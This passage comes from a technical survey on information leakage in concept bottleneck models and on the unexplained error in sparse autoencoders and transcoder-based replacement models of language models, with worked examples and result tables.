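Makonnen and colleagues train one classifier to predict the label from c and another to predict it from both ĉ and c, then subtract the second cross-entropy from the first. As with probes, each cross-entropy overestimates the true uncertainty by an amount that depends on the classifier, so the difference can be too high or too low. If the true leakage is 0.05 bits and the overestimates are 0.01 bits for the first classifier and 0.08 for the second, the result is −0.02 bits, even though leakage cannot be negative.

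The researchers tested the measure on artificial data in which they could control how many features influenced the concepts and how many could leak. The estimates generally fell as the potential for leakage fell, most consistently with XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees. This supports using the measure to rank models by leakage. A few estimates were negative, all in the smallest setting. The experiments didn't compare the estimates with the true amount of leakage, so they don't show how accurate the individual values are.

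Mistakes in the concept labels can also look like leakage. Suppose the encoder in the example outputs 1 for every mass and 0 otherwise, but the annotators mislabeled 10% of the films. The recorded concept carries 0.17 bits of information about the label, while the encoder's output carries 0.31. The concepts-task score is 0.17, even though nothing has leaked. In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) surveyed the datasets used in 123 papers on concept bottlenecks and found noisy annotations in several of the most popular, including the bird photographs and CheXpert, a large set of chest X-rays.

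### A model that bypasses its concepts

To avoid such problems, Skirzyński and colleagues built artificial datasets with known concepts and a known rule for the label. In one, models classify pictures of fictional robots into two types by their body parts. The robots have ten kinds of foot, but the training data and the concept list include only the same six. On robots with the other four kinds, every foot concept is false, so the list doesn't show whether the feet are pointed or flat, which affects the label.

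They computed the scores of Parisini and colleagues for four types of model. They also rounded each model's concept predictions to yes or no. Rounding doesn't change the yes-or-no answer for any concept, so a fall in accuracy suggests that the model was using something other than those answers.

| Model | CTL | ICL | Change in accuracy with own rounded answers (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
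| Standard bottleneck | 0.052 | 0.012 | 0.0 |
| Concept embedding model | 0.098 | 0.024 | −18.0 |
| Probabilistic bottleneck | 0.108 | 0.041 | −17.7 |
| Energy-based bottleneck | 0.002 | 0.000 | −6.0 |

The energy-based model has almost no leakage by either score. Until someone intervenes, it predicts the label directly from the image rather than from its concept values, so those values carry little extra information about the label. Choosing a model by its leakage scores would therefore select the one whose concepts explain its labels least.

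The standard model has the opposite result. Its encoder's output contains some extra information, but rounding the answers changed nothing, which suggests that its head already used rounded values. As with a probe, finding information in the concepts doesn't show that the model uses it.

The leakage scores come from a single training run. The changes in accuracy cover only the robots selected for intervention, whose labels were the most likely to change, so the effect across all robots would be smaller. As in deletion tests, unfamiliar inputs can also distort the result. A head that has only received values such as 0.10 and 0.90 may handle a 0 or 1 badly even if it was using no hidden information.

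In the malignancy example, rounding the encoder's outputs lowers the accuracy from 100% to 75%, so the test detects the leak that the intervention score misses.

The largest effects appeared in models without human concept labels. These "label-free" models decide whether a concept is present using CLIP, a network that scores how well an image matches a phrase. On the robots, with concepts suggested by a language model, accuracy fell by 7.8 points whether the researchers supplied the true values or the model's own rounded answers, so the loss came from removing the extra digits, not from the values themselves.

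On photographs of 25 bird species, replacing all of a label-free model's predicted concept values with the true ones lowered its accuracy from 84.8% to 44.5%. The same replacement raised the accuracy of a model trained on human annotations from 39.6% to 70.6%. These results come from one run, and Skirzyński and colleagues report only the effect of true values for the bird photographs. Some of the drop may be due to differences in how CLIP and the annotators identify a concept such as a wing colour.

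## Should leakage be removed from concept bottlenecks?

Removing a leak usually makes the model less accurate. In the example of the leaking "mass" output, the model labels every film correctly with the leak but only 75% of them correctly without it. Most researchers who study leakage want to remove it anyway, though there is a recent argument for keeping some of it.

### What a leak can spoil

The main complaint about leakage is that a reader can no longer work out the label from the displayed concepts. A doctor may see two films with the same listed concepts, including "no mass", but only one labelled suspicious. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) calls the interpretation of such predictions misleading and reports that the natural ways of reducing leakage don't fully work.

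Correcting a concept can also make predictions worse, because changing its value may erase or alter other information that the value carried. Almudévar and colleagues found that correcting many concepts in a standard bottleneck model sometimes raised its error rate.

A leaked cue may also stop working when the data change. The four outputs in the example were 0.05, 0.10, 0.90 and 0.95, and the head labeled a film suspicious if its output was above 0.075. Suppose a new scanner raises every output by 0.03. All four are still on the correct side of 0.5, so the model still predicts the mass concept with 100% accuracy. But films with neither finding now score 0.08, so the head labels every film suspicious and label accuracy falls to 75%. Makonnen and colleagues classify leakage as a form of shortcut learning, in which a model relies on a cue that happens to work on its training data.

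### Yes-or-no concepts and the links between them

In *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022) give two reasons for the accuracy gap that makes leaky concepts tempting to designers. The concepts may not be sufficient to predict the label, and the part of the model that predicts the concepts may not be expressive enough. Their hard models pass only a 0 or a 1 for each concept to the head that predicts the label.

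Rounding also discards legitimate uncertainty. Suppose a film shows fluid on one side of the chest, but the left-right marker is missing and the image may be mirrored. A standard encoder gives "left" and "right" a probability of 0.5 each. If a hard model draws the two values separately, it gets "both" a quarter of the time and "neither" a quarter of the time, although the encoder has good evidence that exactly one side is affected. An autoregressive model avoids this by predicting the concepts in order, each one conditional on those before it:

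p(c|x) = p(c₁|x) · p(c₂|x, c₁) · … · p(c_k|x, c₁, …, c_{k−1})

An autoregressive concept model draws "left" first and then gives "right" the opposite value, so every draw has fluid on exactly one side. If a doctor corrects "left", the model can update "right" as well. Stochastic bottleneck models serve the same purpose by drawing all the concepts from one joint distribution in which they are correlated.

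*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues, 2022) proposes keeping probabilities but computing them with Monte Carlo dropout, which runs a network repeatedly with random units switched off. The paper reports that these probabilities contain no leaked information.

### A penalty on everything except the concept

Almudévar and colleagues remove the extra information from the encoder's output. Their minimal concept bottleneck model forms each component Z of that output by adding random noise to a number that the encoder computes from the image X. Training then penalises I(Z;X|C), the information that Z gives about the image once the concept C is known.

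The encoder uses only the image, so the distribution of Z for a given film is p(z|x), whatever the concept's label. The definition of mutual information then gives

I(Z;X|C) = E[KL(p(z|x) ‖ p(z|c))]

where KL measures how far one distribution is from another. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two are identical. The average is therefore zero exactly when p(z|x) = p(z|c) for every film that can occur. All films with a mass then produce the same distribution of Z, as do all films without one, so Z can't reveal anything else about the film. A component that ignores the image altogether also has a penalty of zero, which is why the model still needs the usual concept loss.

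Nobody knows p(z|c), so training uses a chosen distribution q(z|c) in its place. This gives an upper bound:

E[KL(p(z|x) ‖ q(z|c))] = I(Z;X|C) + E[KL(p(z|c) ‖ q(z|c))]

For a yes-or-no concept, q is a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, centred on 3 if the concept is present and on −3 if it is absent. The encoder's noise has the same standard deviation, and the penalty becomes half the squared distance between the encoder's number and that centre. The full training loss is

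L_y + β · (concept losses) + γ · (squared distances)

The noise matters as much as the penalty. If an irregular hilum moved the encoder's number from −3 to −2.9, a head that received the exact number could tell without error whether the hilum was irregular. With the noise, the shift gives the head less than 0.002 bits of information about the hilum.

The penalty can't reach zero on realistic data. If two radiologists could label the same film differently, a zero penalty would require p(z|x) for that film to equal both p(z|mass) and p(z|no mass), so Z would carry no information about masses. The strength γ therefore balances removing extra information against keeping real uncertainty about the concept.

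To measure what was left, Almudévar and colleagues withheld some attributes from the concept list and estimated what share of the uncertainty about them the components removed, beyond what the true concepts already explained. On Shapes3D, which consists of computer-generated scenes, the label was the object's shape and the withheld attributes were the floor and wall colours. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, they listed 64 of 143 attributes. On the bird photographs they listed twelve groups of attributes and withheld fifteen. All values are percentages:

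| Model | Shapes3D, withheld information | Shapes3D, label accuracy | CIFAR-10, withheld information | CIFAR-10, label accuracy | Birds, withheld information | Birds, label accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 45.5 | 100.0 | 19.8 | 72.1 | 3.8 | 77.4 |
| Standard bottleneck | 18.1 | 100.0 | 18.5 | 73.8 | 3.8 | 77.6 |
| Concept embedding | 15.8 | 100.0 | 27.2 | 73.1 | 3.9 | 77.5 |
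| Autoregressive | 18.4 | 29.7 | 18.2 | 68.9 | 3.9 | 75.5 |
| Stochastic | 21.8 | 29.7 | 18.3 | 62.3 | 3.6 | 73.5 |
| Minimal, weak penalty | 2.5 | 100.0 | 18.0 | 72.4 | 3.4 | 78.3 |
| Minimal, medium penalty | 0.2 | 32.2 | 18.1 | 70.8 | 2.8 | 77.4 |
| Minimal, strong penalty | 0.0 | 30.1 | 17.6 | 70.5 | 2.4 | 73.5 |

On the photographs, the strong penalty lowers label accuracy by three or four points compared with a standard bottleneck. It removes about a third of the withheld information on the birds but hardly any on CIFAR-10. Concept accuracy on the birds falls only from 96.3% to 95.8%.

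On Shapes3D, the leakage score misses leaked information about shape because it covers only the floor and wall colours. Autoregressive and stochastic models, whose heads receive only hard concepts, reach 29.7% accuracy, so the listed concepts carry little information about the shape. With a weak penalty, the minimal model reaches 100%, so its components must encode the shape itself, yet its leakage score is 2.5%. Accuracy far above what a model's concepts allow is therefore better evidence of a leak than a low score is evidence against one.

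The table is also unfair to the hard models in one respect. Their components contain about as much withheld information as a standard bottleneck's, but the model reduces the values to zeros and ones before passing them to the head. A doctor who sees the same zeros and ones therefore has everything the head used.

Corrections worked better for hard and minimal models than for standard bottlenecks on CIFAR-10 and the bird dataset. Minimal models with a weak or medium penalty did best, especially when only some of the concepts were corrected. On a set of animal photographs where every model leaked little, corrections worked about equally well for all the models.

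### Vectors in place of numbers

Concept embedding models instead allow leakage. For each concept, the head receives the mixture pv⁺ + (1 − p)v⁻. The encoder computes both vectors from the image, so they can carry information unrelated to the concept. If a doctor corrects "mass" to present, p becomes 1 and the head receives v⁺. Any leakage through v⁺ remains after the correction because v⁺ still depends on the image.

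The correction's effect depends on how far apart the vectors are. Raising p from 0.2 to 1 changes the mixture by 0.8(v⁺ − v⁻). If v⁺ and v⁻ are identical, the head receives the same vector whatever the doctor enters, so the displayed probability does not affect the label.

Parisini and colleagues found substantial leakage in these models, but Almudévar and colleagues' results varied by dataset. The vectors held more withheld information than an ordinary network's activations on CIFAR-10, and slightly less than a standard bottleneck's on Shapes3D.

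### The argument for keeping some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, starts from the fact that real concept lists are nearly always incomplete, because experts can't foresee every concept a task will need and annotating thousands of images is expensive. If the image contains information about the label that the true concepts lack (I(Y;X|C) > 0), a model can use that information only through leakage. He assumes that a large loss of accuracy is unacceptable.

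He tested this on the bird photographs by training bottleneck models on different numbers of concepts. Models that limit leakage, such as independently trained ones, lost more accuracy as the number of concepts fell. With 22 of the 112 concepts, an independently trained model identified 47.6% of the birds correctly. A hybrid model with 22 concepts and 500 extra unlabelled activations reached 73.3% when trained with his proposed objective.

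This gap is much larger than the three or four points in Almudévar and colleagues' results. They kept twelve groups of bird attributes, compared with Espinosa Zarlenga's seven, and even their strictest model leaked. How much removing leakage lowers performance therefore depends heavily on how much the concept list leaves out.

He calls leakage benign if each concept's representation splits into a part C̄ that a correction changes and a remainder R that it leaves alone, and if two conditions hold:

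- Sufficiency requires I(Y;R|C) ≈ I(Y;X|C), so the remainders supply everything about the label that the concepts lack.
- Localisation requires I(Y;C̄ᵢ | Rᵢ, other representations) ≈ I(Y;Cᵢ | other concepts), so each concept part still contributes about as much as the true concept would.

The second condition correctly rules out a remainder that contains the whole label, since the concept part would then contribute nothing. But taken literally, it also rules out the most natural remainder in the malignancy example, which contains only the irregular hilum. The true concept "mass" carries 0.31 bits about the label on its own, but 0.5 bits once the hilum is known. The definition needs adjusting for concepts that interact.

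To encourage benign leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the training loss, which is the model's label loss after someone has corrected every concept:

L_int = E[L_y(f(g(x | C := c)), y)]

After full correction, the head receives the true concepts C and the remainder R. If the head is flexible enough, the lowest cross-entropy it can reach is

H(Y|C,R) = H(Y|C) − I(Y;R|C)

H(Y|C) is fixed by the data, so minimising this loss maximises I(Y;R|C), which is the sufficiency condition. The proof assumes that corrections do not change R. Localisation has no such proof, but Espinosa Zarlenga argues that training favours simple solutions, and that using the corrected value where it appears is simpler than encoding the same concept again elsewhere.

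His experiments support this. Several leaky models with 22 concepts, including the large hybrid model, gained nothing from corrections under their original training. With the new term, they improved as he corrected more concepts. Even an ordinary network with no concept loss began to respond to corrections. The 22 units he used for the corrections predicted the matching concepts with an average AUC of 0.81.

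The remedy works best when corrections don't overwrite the leaked information. On animal photographs with only 9 of 85 attributes listed, jointly trained models that use one number per concept were more accurate than the independent model before any corrections, but lost accuracy as more corrections were made.

### Do the concepts still account for the decision?

These results answer the complaint about corrections by showing that a leaky model can respond properly to them. But the main complaint was that a reader can't infer the label from the displayed concepts.

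Espinosa Zarlenga compared the linear heads of the hybrid and independent models by listing the five inputs with the largest weights for each species. On average, the two models shared 4.31 of the five. Two independent models with different random seeds shared 4.45, while a hybrid model without the new loss term shared only 2.01 with an independent one. The hybrid model also predicted concepts almost as accurately as the independent model, with an AUC of 93.7% against 93.9%.

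But an unconstrained activation with a small weight can contribute more to a species' score than a concept with a large weight. A concept's value is at most 1, so with a weight of 2 it adds at most 2. An unconstrained activation with a weight of 0.2 and a value of 15 adds 3, and there are 500 of these activations. The hybrid model's 26-point lead also suggests leakage. After several corrections it was more accurate than the independent model with every concept corrected, which Espinosa Zarlenga himself takes as a sign that it probably uses leaked information. When two species have the same values for all 22 concepts, only the leaked information can separate them, and the displayed explanation is the same for both.

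He replies that this gap remains whenever the list is incomplete, because even a model without leakage can't then fully explain its predictions. This is true of the correct label but not of the model's own decision. For a film with only an irregular hilum, the leaky malignancy model gives the right label, but nobody can see why. A leak-free version wrongly labels the film "not suspicious", but a doctor who sees "no mass" knows exactly why it did so, and can notice that the hilum isn't on the list.

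Espinosa Zarlenga also objects that claims about lost interpretability are unfalsifiable unless critics define interpretability. The loss can be defined as the uncertainty that remains about the model's label once the reader knows the displayed concepts. In the example with yes-or-no displays, this uncertainty is zero bits without the leak and 0.5 bits with it. The rounding test of Skirzyński and colleagues checks something similar in practice, and rounding lowered the accuracy of concept embedding models by 18 points.

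His practical point, that a partial explanation is still useful, is harder to dismiss. Few people would choose a model that misidentifies half the birds just because its mistakes are easy to follow. A hospital might reasonably prefer the leaky model for sorting X-rays by urgency. But if a doctor is supposed to check the model's reasons before acting, a leak defeats the purpose of showing them.

He considers the worry about shortcuts legitimate but sets it aside because every kind of deep network learns them. However, blocking shortcuts is one reason to use a bottleneck. If "chest drain" isn't on the concept list, a strict bottleneck makes it hard for the head to diagnose pneumothorax from the drain, but L_int rewards the remainder for carrying any cue that predicts the label, including the drain.

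### Longer lists from foundation models

A more complete list of concepts would reduce the need for leakage. Large models trained on images and text can label concepts in place of paid experts, which makes long lists affordable. Debole and colleagues tested the quality of these labels by giving several methods the same expert-written lists.

The labels were good in some places and poor in others. On the birds, a model called Grounding DINO had a precision of 97% and a recall of 90%, measured against the human annotations. On CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, the best labelling model managed 69% and 67%. On Shapes3D, the most precise one managed about 30% on both, perhaps because artificial scenes look unlike its training images. The next table compares bottleneck models trained on the different labels, using the LEAK score from the same paper:

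| Dataset | Source of concept labels | Label F1 | Concept AUC | LEAK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D | Original annotations | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.18 |
| Shapes3D | CLIP | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.64 |
| CelebA | Original annotations | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.41 |
| CelebA | Grounding DINO | 0.98 | 0.32 | 0.92 |
| Birds | Original annotations | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.10 |
| Birds | Grounding DINO | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.02 |
| Birds | CLIP | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.01 |

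Guessing normally gives an AUC of 0.5, so the values near 0.3 suggest either an unusual scale or concepts that rank images backwards. Either way, these models predict labels well from concepts that match their names badly. The Shapes3D concept list is sufficient to determine the label, but the CLIP-based model still leaks heavily, so a complete list doesn't prevent leakage if the concept labels are poor. The model with the worst concepts also has the lowest LEAK score in the table.

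### Putting the unexplained part in the open

A side channel is a route from the image to the label that bypasses the concepts. *Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (2025) describes several designs, in which the extra information may be a vector computed from the image. The hybrid model's 500 activations are another example. With a side channel, the concepts no longer need to carry hidden information, but they still may unless the training penalises it.

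The risk is that the head ignores the concepts. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures this with the ratio

CCI = φ_c / (φ_c + φ_y)

where φ_c and φ_y are the contributions of the concepts and the side channel to the model's predictive performance. They are SAGE values, which apply the Shapley idea behind SHAP to the average loss over a dataset. A value near 1 means that the model relies mostly on its concepts. For an ideal model in the malignancy example, CCI would be 0.5 if the side channel carried only the irregular hilum, and 0.19 if it carried the whole label.

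Dropout on the side channel slows that channel's learning, which pushes the model to rely on the concepts. The paper finds that the dropout rate can control the balance between the two, and that less dropout is needed when the concept list is complete. At a rate of 0.1, models stopped relying on the concepts once about 40% of them were missing.

Almudévar and colleagues suggest a similar addition to their minimal model as future work. One extra component would hold the unlisted information, so that the others could stay strictly tied to their concepts. With a linear head, such a model could also show how much the listed concepts and the extra component each contributed to the score for each film. A doctor who saw that the listed concepts contributed −0.4 to the malignancy score and everything else contributed +2.1 would know that the label didn't rest on a mass, but wouldn't know whether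 it rested on the hilum.

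## How much of a network do sparse autoencoders and replacement models leave unexplained?

Sparse autoencoders and replacement models divide a network into a readable part and a remainder, much as a concept bottleneck would if it had an extra component for whatever the named concepts leave out. Unlike concept bottlenecks, they work on already trained networks and don't need a list of concepts. Most published measurements concern language models, which read text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and predict the next token.

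### Training and scoring a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder has an encoder, which turns an activation a into a long list of coefficients s, and a decoder, which uses them to weight the dictionary's directions d in the approximation â. The encoder computes

s = σ(Ua + c)

The function σ sets most coefficients to zero, for example by removing any below a learned threshold. Training adjusts the matrix U, the constants and the directions d to minimise

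‖a − â‖² + λ × (number of nonzero coefficients)

A larger λ gives a sparser code but a worse reconstruction. Researchers call the average number of nonzero coefficients L0. Some versions fix this number directly by keeping only the k largest coefficients, so they need no penalty.

Part of the error comes from the sparsity penalty, which adds λ to the loss for each active feature. Adding a feature whose direction has length 1 and is at right angles to those already in use lowers the squared error by s², where s is the size of the activation's component along that direction. With λ = 0.04, this lowers the total loss only if s is above 0.2. Weaker features are left in the error, even if the network depends on them heavily.

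O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, define the two usual scores:

variance explained = 1 − Var(a − â) / Var(a)

loss recovered = 1 − (L_spliced − L) / (L_zero − L)

Here L is the network's ordinary prediction loss, L_spliced is its loss when â replaces a, and L_zero is its loss when zeros replace a.

Variance explained weights each direction by how much it varies, which may have little to do with how much the network uses it. Suppose an activation has two entries with variances of 99 and 1, and later layers use only the second. A reconstruction that keeps only the first explains 99% of the variance but loses everything those layers use. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries on the language model Qwen3-1.7B and found that doubling L0, the average number of features active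 per token, from 80 to 160 barely changed the variance explained but generally brought the network's loss closer to normal.

Loss recovered is a more relevant measure, but it can make a reconstruction look better than it is. Suppose the network's loss is 3.0, rises to 10.0 when the layer is replaced with zeros, and is 3.2 with the reconstruction. The score is 1 − 0.2/7.0 = 97%. It is this high mainly because zeroing the layer increases the loss so much. A reconstruction that made the network ignore context and predict words by frequency alone, with a loss of 7.0, would still score 43%.

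The rise of 0.2 is sizeable. If the loss uses natural logarithms, the network now gives the correct next token about 18% less probability, on a geometric average. The rise can also be expressed as lost training compute. If loss is proportional to C^−0.05, where C is training compute, a network with a loss of 3.2 needs only (3.0/3.2)²⁰, or 28%, of the compute of one with a loss of 3.0. On that assumption, a score of 97% corresponds to losing nearly three-quarters of the training compute. With an exponent of −0.1, the network would keep 52% of its compute, so the estimate depends heavily on the assumed exponent.

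### What the error consists of

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, found that much of the error is predictable rather than random noise. For sparse autoencoders trained on three language models with 2 to 9 billion weights, a linear function of the activation predicted between 70% and 95% of the variation in the error's squared length, though the fit was worse in the first and last few layers. A linear map also predicted between 15% and 72% of the error vector itself.

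Missing features would make part of a sparse autoencoder's error linearly predictable from the activation a. If the dictionary lacks a direction d that is at right angles to the directions it has, the error contains (d·a)d, which is a linear function of a. If the dictionary has d but the encoder removes coefficients below 0.2, the error equals the coefficient up to 0.2 and then drops to zero, which no linear map can reproduce. The linear part of the error should therefore shrink as the dictionary grows, but the nonlinear part need not.

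In the middle layers, larger dictionaries left less linear error at a fixed L0, but the nonlinear error stayed about the same over several orders of magnitude in dictionary size. In other layers, the nonlinear error fell slightly. Engels and colleagues expect the middle-layer pattern to continue, though this is an extrapolation. If it does, larger dictionaries alone can't remove the nonlinear error. Improving the encoder by choosing the coefficients with a slower search also helped little. It cut the total unexplained variance by 3 to 5% and left the nonlinear part almost unchanged.

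They also suggest that the nonlinear part is different in kind and contains fewer unlearned features, though the evidence for this is more modest. A new dictionary trained on the nonlinear error left 59% of its variance unexplained, compared with 54% for one trained on the linear error, and its features scored about 5 points lower on an automated test of interpretability. Restoring either part of the error alone reduced the network's loss roughly in proportion to that part's size, so the nonlinear part also affects the network's performance.

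Training a dictionary on a single domain can reduce how much it leaves unexplained. O'Neill and colleagues at the company Parsed trained dictionaries on medical text alone and explained about 15 to 20% more variance than general-purpose dictionaries of the same size, with less linear error. But about 183,000 of their 195,000 examples were questions from medical entrance exams, so the dictionaries had a far narrower range of text to represent. They also note that the language model Claude 3 Sonnet can list every London borough, but a general-purpose dictionary of 34 million features had features for only about 60% of them.

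Engels and colleagues describe an experiment by Gurnee in which a sparse autoencoder's error increased the network's loss more than random error of the same size. Two later studies instead compared the autoencoder's error with a change along the difference between two real activations, and found that the autoencoder's error was no more harmful. This may be because later layers are sensitive to only some directions. If they depend on only 10 of 1,000 dimensions, a random error puts on average 1% of its squared length into those 10, whereas the difference between two real activations may put much more there. The autoencoder's error is therefore worse than random noise but apparently no worse than an ordinary change in the activation of the same length, which can still alter the network's answer.

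### A better score from a worse dictionary

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) show in *Sparse but Wrong* that a dictionary with the wrong directions can have lower error than one with the right directions. They generated artificial activations from 50 known features, of which 11 were active on average, and trained a dictionary with L0 set to 5. Its mean squared error was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for a dictionary made of the true features and also limited to 5 at a time.

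The trained dictionary did better by mixing features that tend to occur together. Suppose an X-ray network adds one direction, m, for missing lung markings and another, t, for a chest drain, each of length 1 and at right angles. Of the films with missing markings, 60% also show a drain, and the code can use only one direction per film. Across all the films with missing markings, using m alone leaves an average squared error of 0.6, while using m + 0.6t leaves 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. A doctor would see the feature respond to missing lung markings and have no reason to suspect that it partly stands for a drain.

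Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that when L0 is too low, the correct dictionary isn't a local minimum of the expected error, so training moves away from it. When L0 is too high, the dictionary also mixes features, but many remain correct. The usual plots of error against sparsity would lead a researcher to reject a correct dictionary if its L0 were too low.

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso look for an indirect sign of the right L0. They average the absolute cosine similarity between all pairs of directions, which should be low when few directions share features. In the simulations, this average was lowest at the true L0. On the language model Gemma-2-2b, it indicated the same L0 at which probes using a few features worked best. However, in tests by Kantamneni and colleagues, such probes did no better on average than ordinary ones. Chanin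 and Garriga-Alonso conclude that most commonly used dictionaries have too low an L0.

Their simulations assume that activations really are sparse sums of fixed directions. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) gives some reason to doubt this. Dictionaries usually contain some features that are active on 10 to 50% of tokens, and many researchers suspected a fault in training. Sun and colleagues removed the directions of these frequent features from the activations and trained a new dictionary, which learned very few frequent features. Removing the directions of an equal number of rarer features didn't have that effect. The frequent features therefore seem to come from the network rather than from a fault in training. Some track a token's position in the sentence or paragraph, and they aren't sparse because position is always relevant.

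Other frequent features seem to change meaning with the context. Sun and colleagues pushed the network along such directions and asked another language model which of two opposite features the resulting text matched. The model gave no definite answer in 2 to 5% of cases when it was shown examples from the same passage, and in 53 to 80% when the examples came from other passages. A single label for such a direction would be wrong most of the time, even if the reconstruction were perfect.

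Dictionaries trained on the same network and data can also learn substantially different features if they start from different random points, as Paulo and Belrose found in a 2025 result cited by O'Neill and colleagues. Barez and colleagues list this instability among the method's failure modes. Reconstruction error can't always be used to tell which dictionary is right. For films that may show a mass, an irregular hilum or both, one dictionary could have a direction for each finding, and another could have separate directions for "mass only", "hilum only" and "both". Both reconstruct every film exactly, but the second needs only one active direction per film, so the sparsity penalty favours it even if the network computes the two findings separately.

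A score also needs a baseline, because even arbitrary directions explain some of the variance. For example, if eight directions are spaced 45 degrees apart in a plane, without reference to any data, every vector lies within 22.5 degrees of one of them. A single coefficient then captures at least 85% of the vector's squared length, and about 95% on average if all angles are equally common. Arbitrary directions do much worse in an activation with thousands of dimensions, but a real dictionary may have millions of directions and use a hundred at once. Scoring a random dictionary of the same size and L0 would show how much variance arbitrary directions explain. Fitting a dictionary to an untrained copy of the network would provide a similar baseline for interpretability scores, as it does for probes.

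### Replacement models and error nodes

A dictionary describes one activation at a time, but explaining an answer also requires showing how features in one layer produce those in the next. In a language model, each layer has an attention step, which moves information between tokens, and a small network called an MLP, which processes each token separately. A transcoder imitates the MLP by using the MLP's input to predict its output as a sparse sum of directions.

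Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, built replacement models for two of Anthropic's language models. Their cross-layer transcoders let a feature found in one layer contribute to that layer's MLP output and to all later ones:

ŷₗ = the sum of Wₖ→ₗ sₖ over all layers k up to l

where sₖ lists the feature coefficients found at layer k. For a small 18-layer model, 10 million features gave a reconstruction error of about 11.5%, with 88 features active per token. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, 30 million features gave 21.7%, with 235 active.

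When transcoders replaced every MLP in the small model, the resulting model chose the same next token as the original in about 50% of cases. The test covered only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so agreement would probably be higher on ordinary text, which includes many easy tokens. The errors build up because each transcoder receives activations that earlier ones have already distorted.

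To study a single prompt, researchers use a local replacement model. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism* describes how each reconstruction error is added back so that the MLP outputs stay the same. Ameisen and colleagues also fix the attention patterns at their original values. The local model then gives exactly the original output, but it would do so even if every transcoder predicted zero, because the errors would then equal the full MLP outputs. As with SHAP, an exact total doesn't show whether the individual parts are accurate.

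What matters is how much of the influence passes through features. The researchers draw a graph whose nodes are the input tokens, the active features, the errors and the possible outputs. An error node affects later nodes but has no inputs, so tracing stops there. They take the absolute value of each connection and scale the inputs to every node so that they add up to 1. If A is the resulting matrix, the influence along paths of all lengths is

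B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

The completeness score is the share of nodes' inputs that don't come from error nodes, weighted by each node's influence. The replacement score is the share of the output's influence that can be traced back to the input tokens. If every node gets 80% of its input from features or tokens, completeness is 0.80. The replacement score is then 0.8² = 0.64 if every path has two steps, and 0.41 if every path has four.

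On one prompt, the cross-layer transcoder had a completeness of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. Ordinary transcoders, which write only to their own layer, had 0.78 and 0.37. Completeness is almost the same, so the difference in replacement scores probably comes mostly from the cross-layer transcoder's shorter paths. On another prompt, the average path had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer version and 3.7 with the ordinary one. Raising each completeness score to the power of the matching path length gives 0.60 and 0.40, close to the reported replacement scores.

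Both scores can also understate the effect of errors, because they use absolute values, which don't account for cancellation. Suppose a node receives +5.0 and −4.9 from two features and +0.1 from an error. The error is 1% of the total absolute input but half of the net input of 0.2.

### Shorter paths than the network's own

A cross-layer transcoder's shorter paths are an advantage only if the network's own computation follows them. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) tests this on a toy network whose computation is known. One layer computes whether exactly one of the inputs a and b is true and whether exactly one of c and d is true, and the next layer combines the two results. The transcoder reproduced every output without using any features in the second of these layers. It had replaced the two steps with a lookup table from inputs to outputs.

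The training objective penalizes activating a new feature in a later layer more than letting an already active feature write to that layer as well, so a cross-layer transcoder can leave out intermediate steps. The evidence from real language models is preliminary. On Gemma-2-2b, nearly all of the influence on the output came from features in the first two layers when a cross-layer transcoder was used, but was spread fairly evenly across layers with ordinary transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge the risk. In one of their examples, ordinary transcoders show features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other over several layers, and the cross-layer graph omits this interaction.

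To check their graphs, Ameisen and colleagues changed features in the original network and compared the effects with the graphs' predictions. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of switching off the first. They also made the same change in the local replacement model and in the original network. One layer later, the effects in the two pointed in similar directions (cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the discrepancies grew substantially over further layers. The graphs are therefore more reliable for a feature's immediate effects than for long chains of effects.

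People also see much less than the full graph. For one prompt, a version of the graph with 236 nodes had a completeness of 0.87, the default version with 55 nodes had 0.70, and one with 27 nodes had 0.58. Researchers then group similar features by hand and pick out an interesting part of the graph. Ameisen and colleagues didn't measure how much of the behaviour these final diagrams explain. The grouping matters because single features can be very narrow. For example, no single feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku was active on all twelve prompts that the model completed with "during".

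The scores don't measure everything the graph leaves out. Because the attention patterns are fixed, the graph can't explain why the model moved information from one token to another, even if its completeness is 1. For a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer "B" to a feature for the token after "(B)" in the question, but it didn't show how the model identified 1945 as the correct answer.

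### Simplified models on unfamiliar inputs

Researchers normally measure the unexplained part of a network on text similar to the training text. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, tested simplified models on text that differed from the training text. They trained small language models to match 20 types of bracket, nested up to 10 deep, and then simplified the vectors that determine where each model attends.

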